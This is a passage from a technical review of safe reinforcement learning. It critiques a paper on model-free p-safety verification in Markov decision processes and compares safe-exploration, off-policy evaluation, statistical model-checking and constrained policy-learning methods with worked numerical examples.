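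A shortage of data can't explain the shortfall. If the random starts were spread evenly, about 1.25 million episodes began in state 6. The fraction of these that entered the forbidden set would estimate the risk with a standard error of about 0.00016, roughly a hundredth of the shortfall.

The step sizes are a more likely cause. Under the rule printed with the algorithm, they appear to have a finite sum, which would break the convergence condition and could leave estimates that start at 0 permanently too low. The effect could also differ between the two policies, because a policy whose runs last longer needs more total correction, and a cautious policy may well take longer to finish. This would fit the better results for the policy under test, but the printed results are not enough to confirm it. The simulation may also have used a different rule from the one in the text.

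The comparison also uses the wrong values for the true risks of the behaviour policy in states 1 and 2. The algorithm runs the uniform policy in these states, which lie outside the proxy set, but the listed values fit a policy that chooses its actions there with probabilities 0.96 and 0.04. The same mistake would affect state 6 if runs from it can pass through state 1 or 2.

Both problems are easy to fix. Recomputing the true values for the mixed policy would show how large the errors are, and repeating the simulation with step sizes whose sum is infinite would show whether the errors shrink. The proof of the fixed point doesn't depend on either check. Until someone runs them, the experiment supports the estimates for the policy under test much better than those for the policy that exposes the machine to danger.

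## What learning without safety violation means

The title of *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* seems to rule out accidents, but its twelve-state simulation must have entered the forbidden set hundreds of thousands of times. There is no contradiction, because the paper counts a violation only if the risk of an episode exceeds p. Papers on safe learning use similar phrases for three different promises:

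- The process never enters a forbidden state during learning.
- In each episode, the probability of entering a forbidden state is at most p.
- The total number of forbidden visits stays below a fixed bound, however long learning lasts.

Limiting the probability of an accident in each episode to p doesn't limit the total number of accidents, because N episodes can bring pN accidents on average. With a risk of 5% per episode, at least one accident is more likely than not within 14 episodes. A limit on the total can still allow the first episode to be certain to end in an accident.

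Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu promise to meet a limit in each episode. In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues say they aim to meet the limit during learning with arbitrarily high probability.

The simulation shows how much harm such a promise allows. Each of its 10⁷ episodes starts in a random living state, and the behaviour policy's listed true risks average 0.0638 over these states. This implies about 640,000 forbidden visits, while the limit of p = 0.1 would have allowed a million. The 640,000 is approximate because, as explained earlier, some of the listed risks belong to a slightly different policy. The policy under test has an average risk of 0.607 and would have caused about 6 million forbidden visits.

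### Why zero visits is impossible without prior knowledge

Suppose two MDPs are identical except for one action a in one living state x. The action leads to the goal in the harmless MDP and directly into U in the harmful one. The algorithm's input does not identify which MDP it is running in.

Until the algorithm first takes action a in state x, its observations have the same distribution in both MDPs, so its probability of ever taking a in x is also the same in both. If this probability is positive, the algorithm may enter U in the harmful MDP. An algorithm that guarantees zero visits to U in both MDPs must therefore never take a in x, so its observations always have the same distribution in both.

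A policy that always takes a in x has a safety function at x equal to 0 in the harmless MDP and 1 in the harmful one. An estimate based on the same data can't be close to both values, so in at least one of the MDPs its average error is at least one half, no matter how many episodes are observed.

Allowing a small probability of an accident doesn't help much either. Suppose the algorithm may enter U with probability at most 5% over its whole lifetime, and an untried command might have a risk of 2%. It can try the command twice, with a total risk of 3.96%, but a third trial would raise this to 5.9%. Two trials without a fall give almost no evidence about whether the risk is 2%.

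Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, also call keeping every visited state safe without prior knowledge "an impossible task". Mazumdar and colleagues make the stronger claim that a policy can be assessed online only by applying it. Their own off-policy method shows that this claim is too strong, although the behaviour policy must still try the actions that the assessed policy would take.

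### What each trial costs

If an action has a one-step risk r, each trial leads into U with probability r, whatever happened before. So n trials lead to n·r forbidden visits on average.

The baseline policy's probability of choosing the action doesn't appear in this formula. If the baseline chooses it with probability ε at each visit to the state, collecting n trials takes n/ε visits on average. If ε is ten times smaller, this action adds a tenth as much risk per visit, but the algorithm needs ten times as many visits, so the same expected harm is spread over more episodes.

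For a command with a risk of 2%, 5,000 trials cause 100 falls on average and give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. A baseline that uses the command once in 6,000 visits to the cell would need 30 million visits to collect this data. For small risks, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of falls, so an estimate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 falls, however small the risk is.

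The comparison between 640,000 and 6 million visits assumes the same number of episodes for both policies. For the same precision, the saving can be much smaller. In state 3 of the five-state example, suppose the policy under test, which chooses each action half the time, needs 1,000 visits to reach some level of precision. Using the variances from the previous section, the weighted method needs the following:

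| How often the baseline takes the dangerous action | Visits to state 3 | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 10% | 3,519 | 281 |
| 4% | 8,507 | 272 |
| 0.05% | 666,833 | 267 |

Caution avoids at most a third of the accidents, because two thirds of the noise in the first row comes from the outcomes of the dangerous action, and only more trials of that action can reduce it. It would help more to use an estimator that counts the outcomes of each action separately and combines them using the policy's known probabilities. The algorithm could then reach the same precision with about 133 accidents.

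Caution is still worthwhile if the owner can repair the robot between episodes but can't accept a high risk in any one of them. But it can backfire when the algorithm uses its estimates to improve the policy. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safer policy produces fewer unsafe samples, which worsens the estimate of what is safe and eventually makes the policy less safe.

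### Known risks at the border

Prior knowledge can replace some or all of the dangerous trials. For example, the group's 2023 method assumes that the one-step risks at the border are known. An algorithm may still need to learn where an action leads when it doesn't lead into U.

Suppose the policy under test always uses a command with a known risk of 2% in a border cell. If the other 98% of moves reach the dock, the safety function is 0.02. If they leave the robot in the same cell, it keeps trying until it falls, and the safety function is 1. An algorithm that has never tried the command can't distinguish these cases.

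To avoid trials, the designer must also know the other successors, or at least an upper bound on their risk. If S is at most s in every living state the action might lead to, the risk after taking the action is between κ and κ + (1 − κ)s. When s is small, this range may be narrow enough. Otherwise, the robot has to try the command, and each trial still carries a 2% risk. But it needs fewer trials, because nearly all of them show where the robot goes next, while only one in fifty ends in a fall.

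The known risk of one policy can also bound the risk of another. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate bound the probability that a new policy violates a safety property, using the maximum ratio of its action probabilities to those of a safe base policy. A simple version applies to the border. If a run visits the border at most k times and the importance ratio never exceeds ρ, where ρ is at least 1, no run is more than ρᵏ times as likely under the new policy, so the new policy's risk is at most ρᵏ times the baseline risk.

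For the policy that chooses each action half the time, ρ is 5. From state 3, the bound is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, which equals the true probability. From state 1, a run can visit two border states, so the bound is 25 × 0.0872 = 2.18, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The method is useful only for policies that stay close to the baseline.

### Safety values that vary smoothly

Turchetta and colleagues assume that danger can be detected before an accident happens. Each state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold, and the algorithm can take noisy measurements of it. The safety values of any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, so nearby states have similar values. The transitions are known and deterministic.

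The algorithm models the values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a measurement at one point also informs predictions at nearby points. It starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it as follows:

1. The model gives each state a confidence interval for its safety value.
2. A new state passes the safety test if the lower limit at some state already in the safe set, minus L times the distance, still meets the threshold.
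3. The new state must also be reachable in one step from the safe set and have a route back through states that pass the test.
4. Among the safe states whose measurement might expand the set, the algorithm visits the most uncertain one and updates the model.

If a state's lower limit is 10 units above the threshold and L is 4 units per metre, every state within 2.5 metres passes the safety test. The algorithm can therefore judge those states safe without visiting them, which is why the impossibility argument doesn't apply. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole exploration, the algorithm never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds all the states it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

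Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, using a map of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe action.

The simulation used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They extended √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations on either side of the estimate, whereas the theorem's formula with δ = 5% would give hundreds of standard deviations by the last iteration. With the narrower intervals, a value whose lower limit lies exactly at the threshold has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is correct. The result is encouraging for this terrain, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with intervals wide enough for the guarantee to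 apply.

If the smoothness assumption is false, the method can fail without warning. For example, a narrow shaft between two measured points could pass the safety test, and the error would not show up in the data until the rover drove in. The method also needs a graded measurement, but the accident signal c is 0 on every move until the robot falls, so cells at the edge of the stairs look the same as cells along the far wall. The robot would need a sensor, such as a range sensor, that measures the distance to the edge.

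### Dynamics that change gradually

The transitions may themselves be unknown. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that similar actions from similar states have similar results. This property is called Lipschitz continuity. If the robot has moved from state s' to s'' with action a', then action a from state s must end within

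L_s × d(s, s') + L_a × d(a, a')

of s''. Here d is the distance between two states or two actions, and L_s and L_a are known constants. Each recorded move gives such a region, and the true outcome lies where all the regions overlap. If the whole overlap is inside the safe set, the action is safe, and s joins the set because the robot can return from it.

In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line. It moves freely between −3 and 3, but mud shortens its jumps outside this range and stops it completely at 9 or more units from 0. L_s is 3 in this system, so if the robot has recorded a jump from 3 to 0, the same jump from 4 must end within 3 units of 0. That range is inside the initial safe set, so the robot can return from any position between 3 and 4. It can then explore there, record new jumps and expand the set again.

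The guarantee involves no probability, but it depends on the constants. If the designer mistakenly set L_s to 0.5, the same recorded jump would certify every position up to 9, where the robot is stuck forever. Constants that are too large are safe but slow the expansion. In a second simulation, on hilly ground, no single constant holds everywhere, so Bıyık and colleagues use 1.4, which is valid in the central region but would fail beyond about 7.5, outside the range they sample.

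The argument fails when outcomes are random. If a command works 98% of the time and otherwise causes a fall, the first trial will probably succeed. The algorithm then records that result as the only possible one and treats the command as safe from then on. Bıyık and colleagues limit the method to deterministic systems and say that extending it to random ones would lose the deterministic guarantee. They also note that the number of states on the boundary of the safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

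### A way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return home. The designer starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible models of the system. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the robot at a random time, a return policy brings it home with probability at least δ, so a higher δ means more safety. The probability of returning accounts for both the randomness of the moves and the uncertainty about the model.

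Planning with the average model would give the wrong answer. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, each with probability one half. Once the robot is past the gate, its chance of getting home is 50%, however often it tries the gate. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so the robot would be certain to get home eventually.

Safety also depends on the whole policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state but repeat it different numbers of times. The method therefore expands a set of permitted policies rather than safe states. As the robot observes more of its surroundings, its belief narrows, and some routes that were too uncertain become acceptable.

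The belief must link different parts of the model. A rover that sees the height of a square learns about all the moves into and out of it before trying any of them. If the belief treated every move as independent, the rover could learn about a move only by making it, and the impossibility argument would apply again.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces the uncertain model with its average and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In one test, a move has an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the algorithm treats the 20% chance of failure as 40%. It therefore allows the move only if δ is at most 0.6.

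Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a Martian area of 2 by 1 kilometres, and measured how far exploration reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of the height map:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A required safety probability of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

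The guarantee depends on how accurate the rover's belief about the terrain is. The model describes only heights, so it would not account for a patch of soft sand on level ground that could trap the rover. Turchetta and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to each step, not to the whole exploration. If a rover used its full 2% risk allowance at each of 35 steps, its chance of still being able to return would be about one half.

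### Learning from the first accident

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) accepts some accidents but limits their total number. It starts with a choice between machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The algorithm tries machines at random and permanently discards any that causes damage. A machine with damage probability μ lasts 1/μ trials on average. Exposure is the number of times the algorithm uses unsafe machines. If there are two unsafe machines, with damage probabilities of 2% and 0.1%, the expected exposure is at most 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 trials, but at most two accidents occur. The algorithm never discards a safe machine.

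Their barrier learner extends this to MDPs. It initially treats every state-action pair as safe, then marks a pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. The learner therefore also identifies actions that are harmless at first but make a later accident unavoidable.

In the five-state example, only action 1 in states 2 and 3 is unsafe in this sense. If the algorithm repeatedly tests a random unmarked state-action pair from the living states, it finds both unsafe pairs after ten tests on average, with exactly two accidents. Estimating the risk in state 3 took over a hundred accidents because it requires a numerical value, while the barrier learner only has to determine whether the risk is zero.

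The expected detection time is finite in any finite MDP, but it grows with the number of state-action pairs, the delay before damage appears, and the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can test any pair on request, which poses the same practical problem as starting each run in a random state.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses the related fact that, after N trials of an action, the probability that it leads to a state outside the estimated set of successors is at most proportional to 1/N.

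A zero-risk test is too strict for many p-safety problems. The robot's detour along the far wall has a 2% risk, which meets a 5% limit, but the barrier learner would reject it after the first fall. If every command at the border occasionally slips, the learner eventually marks them all as unsafe, and it may then reject the states that lead there too.

Castellano and colleagues allow a positive risk only in the problem of choosing between machines. Their test discards a machine once the damage record is sufficiently more likely under a risk at the limit than under a chosen lower risk. For a limit of 5%, a lower risk of 2.5% and a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine at or below the lower risk, their formula gives an average of at most 301 trials per unsafe machine. The formula leaves out how far the last accident can push the result past the test's threshold. Including this raises the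 bound to about 370 trials, or 18 accidents for a machine just above the limit.

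## From an estimate to a verdict

Suppose the robot's owner has run TD(0) for a month, the estimated risk of a new policy is 4%, and the limit p is 5%. The convergence theorem only describes the estimate after infinitely many episodes, so it doesn't justify approving the policy. *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* gives no error bar for a finite number of episodes and no rule for when to stop. Its simulation runs for a preset 10⁷ episodes, and its closing comparison uses true values computed from a model that the owner of a real robot doesn't have.

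It is not safe to rely on the estimate having settled, because the curve flattens whenever the step size shrinks, whether or not the estimate is correct. In the twelve-state experiment, the estimate for the behaviour policy in state 6 ended at about half the true risk.

### Error and failure probability

No finite amount of data can rule out an unlucky sample, so a verdict needs two numbers. The error ε is how far the estimate Ŝ may be from the true value S. The failure probability δ is the chance that the data are misleading enough to break this promise:

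P(|Ŝ(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The owner can then accept the policy at x if Ŝ(x) + ε ≤ p and reject it if Ŝ(x) − ε > p. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the owner accepts the policy if the estimate is 0.09 or less and rejects it if the estimate is above 0.11. For estimates in between, the owner needs more data to decide.

δ describes the procedure, not the policy. With δ = 1%, at most one test in a hundred, on average, produces an estimate outside the stated error. This doesn't mean that an accepted policy has a 99% chance of being safe, which would also depend on how many unsafe policies the owner tests.

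If the owner repeats the test with a smaller ε after an undecided result, the failure probabilities add up. Using δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the next and so on keeps the total below δ. A policy whose risk is exactly p may never get a verdict.

### The simplest test

The simplest way to get a verdict is to run the policy under test for N independent episodes from x and count the fraction that enter U. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

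P(|Ŝ(x) − S(x)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to δ gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 26,500 episodes. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes, but reducing δ to 0.001 takes only 43% more. N doesn't depend on the number of states or the transition probabilities, but every episode must end.

The bound assumes the worst case, a risk of one half. If the true risk is 2%, the outcomes vary much less, and a normal approximation suggests that about 1,300 episodes are enough for the same precision.

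A yes-or-no answer can need far fewer episodes than an estimate. If S is above 0.1, the probability of 29 episodes without an accident is below 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 episodes without an accident are enough to reject the hypothesis that S exceeds 0.1 at the 5% level. At the same level, a limit of 0.05 takes 59 episodes and a limit of 0.01 takes 299.

This test fails many good policies. A policy with a risk of 5%, half the limit, gets through 29 episodes without an accident only 23% of the time. A test of 100 episodes that allows up to four accidents passes the same policy 44% of the time, and it is also less likely to pass a policy above the limit (at most 2.4%).

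The owner must also fix the number of episodes in advance. If the count restarts after each accident, any policy with a risk below 1 will eventually produce 29 clean episodes in a row. A policy with a 20% risk takes about 3,200 episodes on average, including about 640 accidents.

Checking every living state takes more episodes. For the twelve-state MDP, dividing δ = 0.01 among the eight living states gives about 36,900 episodes per state, or 295,000 in total, about one thirty-fourth of the 10⁷ in the TD(0) experiment. The policy under test would enter the forbidden set about 180,000 times, compared with roughly 640,000 times for the cautious behaviour policy in the TD(0) experiment. The final TD(0) errors for the policy under test were all below 0.01, ranging from 0.0004 to 0.0061, but an operator without the true values couldn't have known that.

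Running the policy directly can therefore cause fewer accidents overall. It still breaks the p-safety rule, because the average risk in each of those episodes would be 61%, above the 10% limit.

### What cautious data cost

The alternative is to run the baseline policy and weight each outcome by the importance ratio. In the twelve-state MDP, the rarer action, which the baseline takes with probability 0.04, has a ratio of 12.5, so a weighted outcome lies between 0 and 12.5 instead of between 0 and 1. The sample size in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of this range, so it becomes 12.5², or about 156, times as large.

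When a run includes several decisions in proxy states, their ratios multiply. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use the per-decision form of this estimator, which weights each reward by the product of the ratios up to that point. An accident happens at the end of a run, so its weight includes every earlier ratio. For ε = δ = 0.01, the sample sizes are:

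| Proxy decisions in a run | Largest possible weight | Episodes required by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Policy under test, no weighting | 1 | 26,500 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 4.1 million |
| 2 | 156 | 647 million |
| 3 | 1,953 | 101 billion |

These figures overstate the difficulty, because Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the outcomes but doesn't account for how rarely the largest ones occur. In state 5, the listed risks of 0.5 and 0.04 are consistent with a single decision in which the rarer action always leads to the forbidden set. The weighted outcome is then 12.5 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 6, compared with 0.25 under the policy being tested, so the same precision takes about 24 times as many episodes rather than 156 times as many.

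Even so, running 24 times as many episodes at a risk of 4% causes nearly twice as many accidents as running the original number at 50%. Subtracting a good provisional estimate from each outcome before weighting it, as TD(0) does, lowers the variance to 1.63. The baseline then needs 6.5 times as many episodes and causes about half as many accidents as the policy under test. TD(0) also avoids multiplying ratios together, since each update uses only one. But it is difficult to derive an error bar that reflects these advantages.

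Chen and colleagues choose the behaviour policy that minimises the variance, subject to a limit on its expected cost. The cost may be at most 1 + ε times that of the policy under test, where ε here is a tolerance for extra cost. They use a relative limit because there may be no policy that meets a fixed one. With ε = 0, collecting data has no higher expected cost than running the policy under test, but if that policy has a risk of 61%, the behaviour policy may have the same risk.

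The approach also helps less when the quantity to estimate is the danger itself. Take a state with one harmless action and one that always fails. The behaviour policy with the lowest variance always chooses the failing action, because the harmless one contributes nothing to the estimate. With a tolerance of 0, the cost limit prevents the behaviour policy from choosing the failing action more often than the policy under test does, so the best permitted behaviour policy is the policy under test. The savings arise when reward and cost are different quantities, such as the efficiency of a cooling system and the risk of overheating.

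### Bounds from both sides

Statistical model checking uses random runs of a system to decide, with a stated confidence, whether it meets a requirement. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) extended it to MDPs with no limit on run length. The method estimates the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a target set. If the target is U, this probability is the risk of the most dangerous policy. If the target is E and every run ends, 1 minus this probability is the risk of the safest policy.

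The algorithm observes only which state follows each action. It keeps an upper and a lower bound for every state-action pair, starting at 1 and 0. Both bounds are 1 at the target and 0 at the other terminal state. A state's bound is the highest among its actions, because the policy may choose any of them. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Start a run from the initial state. In each state, choose at random among the actions with the highest upper bound.
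2. Each time the run uses a pair, record the current bounds of the next state.
3. After m uses of the pair, average the recorded upper bounds. If the average is more than 2η below the pair's upper bound, lower that bound to the average plus η. Update the lower bound in the same way, from below.
4. If the change is too small, stop updating that bound after a further failed attempt. Any successful update elsewhere reopens the question, because the next states' bounds may have improved.
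5. Stop when the two bounds at the initial state are less than ε apart.

Suppose m is 1,000, η is 0.01 and the target is the forbidden state of the five-state example. If 800 of the first 1,000 uses of action 1 in state 3 lead to the forbidden state, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.81 and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.79. Later updates carry this information back to states 2 and 1.

The margin η protects against unlucky samples. Each successful update moves a bound by at least η, and every bound stays between 0 and 1, so the number of attempted updates is finite. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error in each attempt, and adding these chances gives the overall δ.

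*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the method and corrects several errors. The 2014 proof had applied a bound for independent events to dependent ones. It also included the claim that the algorithm eventually follows a nearly optimal policy, which the revision disproves with a counterexample. The new proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops and the true value lies between its bounds.

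### Promises that go round in a circle

An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the process can stay forever and travel between any two states. For example, two cells form an end component if the robot can move back and forth between them forever. End components prevent the upper bounds from falling.

Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that also fits the robot. From cell A, the robot can only drive to cell B. From B, it can return to A or try a ramp that leads to the stairwell or the dock with equal probability. The highest possible risk is one half. But however much data the robot collects, the upper bound in A stays at 1 because the bound in B is 1, and the bound in B stays at 1 because the robot could return to A.

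The remedy is to merge the two cells into one state and keep only the actions that lead out. The ramp is then the only way to the stairwell, and the upper bound falls to one half. If a component has no way out and contains no target state, its value is 0.

If the model is known, a program can find end components from its transitions. Otherwise, the algorithm has to infer them from long runs in which the same actions keep recurring, which requires a known lower limit on the positive transition probabilities. For example, if every possible move has a probability of at least 1% and an action is used 459 times without producing a particular move, the algorithm can rule out that move with 99% confidence. Without such a limit, it could miss an exit with a probability of one in a million, although a robot that circled long enough would eventually take it.

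The assumption of Mazumdar and colleagues that every run ends under every policy excludes end components among the living states.

### What the guarantee takes

In the 2024 version, the algorithm needs the initial state, the available actions, a way to recognize target states, an upper bound on the number of actions and a lower bound on the transition probabilities when actions are chosen at random. It must also be able to restart the system. It doesn't need a p-safe policy, a proxy set or any transition probability.

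This generality makes the guarantee extremely expensive. For an MDP without end components, the margin is

η = (ε/2) × p_min^|S| / (3|S|)

where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the lower limit on the transition probabilities. The power of |S| covers the worst case, a long chain in which information from the far end barely affects the start. In the five-state example, p_min is 0.05, because the rarest move has a probability of 10% and a random choice between two actions halves it. For ε = δ = 0.01, the formulas give an η of about 10⁻¹⁰ and an m of about 1.6 × 10²¹. The algorithm would need that many uses of a pair before its first update.

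Brázdil and colleagues call their bounds "rather impractical" and present the result mainly as proof that such a guarantee is possible. They suggest using tighter statistics and specific knowledge of the system. Related methods that bound each transition probability separately scale better.

The verdict also depends only on the highest and lowest risks across all policies. If the highest risk is at most p, every policy is p-safe, and if the lowest risk exceeds p, none is. In the five-state example, the risks from state 1 range from 0 to 0.8, so with p = 0.5 the method cannot determine whether a particular policy is p-safe. The owner could fix the policy under test and apply the method to the resulting process, but the robot would then have to run that policy.

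The method also does not limit harm while it samples. With U as the target, it favours the actions with the highest upper bound on risk, and in the example it would eventually settle on runs that end in the forbidden state 80% of the time. With E as the target, it comes to favour safe actions, but only after trying the dangerous ones often enough to lower their bounds. The method is therefore best suited to a simulator, where this does no damage.

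### A verdict from safe data

To reach a verdict in finite time while collecting data p-safely, a method needs a p-safe behaviour policy that tries every relevant action at a known minimum rate. It also needs error bars that are valid when the method stops, and a way to calculate how errors in individual states affect the safety function.

The evolution equation shows how errors in the estimated transition probabilities affect the safety function. Suppose that, in every living state, the estimated probability of each set of next states under the policy being tested is within d of the true one. The safety function computed from these estimates is then within d × L of the true one, where L is the policy's expected run length. The docking robot takes ten steps on average, so this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 if d is at most 0.001. Longer runs therefore need more precise estimates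 as well as more time.

The method should also aim for a verdict rather than a precise estimate, since some policies fail very quickly. In state 5 of the twelve-state MDP, p is 0.1 and the policy under test chooses the rarer action half the time. The policy can be p-safe there only if that action's one-step risk is at most 0.2. If the owner plans to try the action twice, a risk that low gives at most a 4% chance that both trials end in the forbidden set. The baseline would need about 50 visits to state 5 for two trials. The listed risks suggest that the action always fails, in which case two accidents could have been enough to reject the policy at the 5% level.

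Acceptance takes longer because it requires evidence from every state that matters. Suppose the policy under test always uses a certain command in one border cell, after which the run ends, and the limit is 5%. The owner needs 59 clean trials of that command. The earlier baseline for runs of up to 100 steps tries each unproven command about once in 6,000 visits, so the trials take about 354,000 visits to that cell alone.

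*SaVeR* (2024) also addresses data collection for safe policy evaluation in MDPs with finitely many states. For policy learning, Mazumdar and colleagues use confidence sets for the transition probabilities, which provide the kind of error bars that TD(0) lacks.

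## Learning the best policy under a p-safety constraint

TD(0) estimates the risk of a given policy. In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues studied how to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose risk from the initial state is at most p. If the transition probabilities were known, the linear program described earlier would find this policy. Their algorithm uses estimated probabilities instead, and before each episode it solves a modified version of the program that allows for errors in the estimates.

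Using the estimates directly in the original program would be dangerous. If the robot has used a command at the edge of the stairs three times without falling, the estimated risk is 0, and the program would treat the command as perfectly safe. Overestimating the risk is also harmful, because the program might never again choose a good command that went badly on its first trial.

### One episode, step by step

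1. For each state x and action a, the algorithm counts the past uses, N(x, a), and how many of them led to each state y. The ratio of the two counts is the estimated probability P̂(x, a, y).
2. It calculates an error margin ε(x, a, y) for each estimate and adds the margins over all possible next states. The sum ε̂(x, a) is the total uncertainty about that action.
3. It searches for the policy and the transition model P̃ that together give the highest expected reward. Every probability in P̃ must lie within its margin, and each action earns a bonus of ε̂(x, a) on top of its reward.
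4. The search must respect a tightened safety limit. The expected sum of κ̂ + 3ε̂ over the run must be at most p, where κ̂ is the estimated one-step risk.
5. If a solution exists, its policy controls the whole episode. Otherwise, the baseline policy does.
6. The algorithm adds the new transitions to its counts.

The algorithm therefore uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of safety. An unfamiliar action gets a high estimated reward, but also a high estimated risk, which counts toward the limit p.

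Step 3 is not a linear program as written because it multiplies two unknowns, the use of each action and the probabilities in P̃. Replacing each product with a single unknown, the expected number of times that action a takes the process from x to y, makes all the constraints linear. It also makes the program larger. With 1,000 states and four actions, the program has about four million unknowns, and the algorithm has to solve it again before every episode.

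### How wide the margins are

The margins come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives narrower intervals when the observed outcomes vary little. Apart from a minor correction for small counts, the formula is

ε(x, a, y) = √(4P̂(1 − P̂)L / N) + 14L / (3N), with L = ln(2|X||A|K / w)

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, K is the planned number of episodes, and w sets the permitted failure probability. In the five-state example with K = 10,000 and w = 0.01, L is 16.8 and the second term is about 78/N. This term applies to every possible next state, including those the process never reaches.

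Suppose the process has used action 1 in state 3 a thousand times, with 800 accidents. The estimated risk is 0.8, with a margin of 0.18. This margin is wider than the 0.025 of a standard 95% interval for a single proportion because all the algorithm's intervals must hold at once, in every episode. Adding the margins for the five next states gives a total uncertainty of 0.6. Each use of the action therefore counts as 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.6 against an allowance of 0.5.

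### Where the factor three comes from

The proof compares the true safety function with the one that the program calculates from κ̂ and P̃. At each step, two errors can make the calculated risk too low:

- The true one-step risk may exceed κ̂, by at most ε̂.
- The true probabilities of moving to other living states may differ from those in P̃. Both models lie within ε of the estimate P̂, so they can be up to 2ε apart. Since the safety function is never above 1, this adds at most 2ε̂.

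The total is 3ε̂ per step, so the true risk over the run is at most the expected sum of κ̂ + 3ε̂, which the program keeps at or below p.

The factor is larger than it needs to be. Twice the total uncertainty would be enough, because the first error involves only forbidden next states and the second involves only living ones. The argument doesn't use the margins on goal states, so the penalty could leave them out.

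### What "safe with probability at least 1 − 2w" covers

By the theorem, the learned policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2w. The 2w accounts for the chance that misleading data put a true transition probability outside its interval. The proof adds up this chance over all intervals and all K episodes, so the guarantee holds for the whole learning period at once. With w = 0.01, there is at least a 98% chance that every episode's policy has a risk of at most p.

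Accidents within that limit are still allowed. In the remaining 2% of cases, the theorem doesn't limit the risk. Assessed before learning starts, the probability of an accident in any given episode is therefore at most p + 2w, or 0.52 in the example.

The designer must fix K in advance because it appears in the margins. This is a minor restriction, since the margins depend on the logarithm of K.

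### How long the baseline stays in control

At first the penalties are so large that the tightened program has no solution. In the five-state example, every run uses an action in state 1, so the penalty for at least one of these actions must be no larger than the allowance of 0.5. An action's penalty falls to that level after about 4,300 uses. The baseline policy chooses each action half the time, so this condition alone requires about 8,600 episodes.

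The run must then pass through state 2 or state 3, which adds further penalties. With the baseline's average visit counts, the program first becomes feasible after about 14,600 episodes. If K is 10,000, the baseline therefore controls every episode and the algorithm never uses what it has learned. If K is 20,000, the wait rises to 15,200 episodes.

Two changes to the formulas would shorten the wait. The proof first derives a narrower interval, in which the second term is 43/N, and then loosens it to simplify the expression. (The looser form does leave room for processes that visit a state several times per run, which the proof otherwise overlooks.) The other change is the smaller safety penalty described above. For K = 10,000, the effect is as follows:

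| Version | Episodes before the program is feasible |
|---|---|
| As published | 14,600 |
| Narrower intervals | 8,000 |
| Smaller safety penalty | 6,500 |
| Both changes | 3,500 |

Knowing the proxy set doesn't help here. A designer who treats all three living states as proxy states gets a feasible program after about 10,200 episodes, because the baseline then concentrates on one action in state 1 and the designer learns about that action faster.

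The policy remains cautious after the program becomes feasible. It would need more than a million episodes to use 90% of the risk allowance, and its reward would then be about 4% lower than that of the best p-safe policy.

The algorithm takes much longer on larger systems. Suppose the robot has 50 cells, four commands and a route of 20 moves, with p = 5%, w = 0.01 and K = 10 million. Even without the first term of the margin, the algorithm would have to use each command on the route about 7.5 million times before it could leave the baseline.

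In Mazumdar and colleagues' simulation, the learned policy's reward approaches the best possible value, and its risk stays below p in every episode. They don't state the number of episodes, but it must have been far more than 15,000 if the simulation used the published margins.

### Regret

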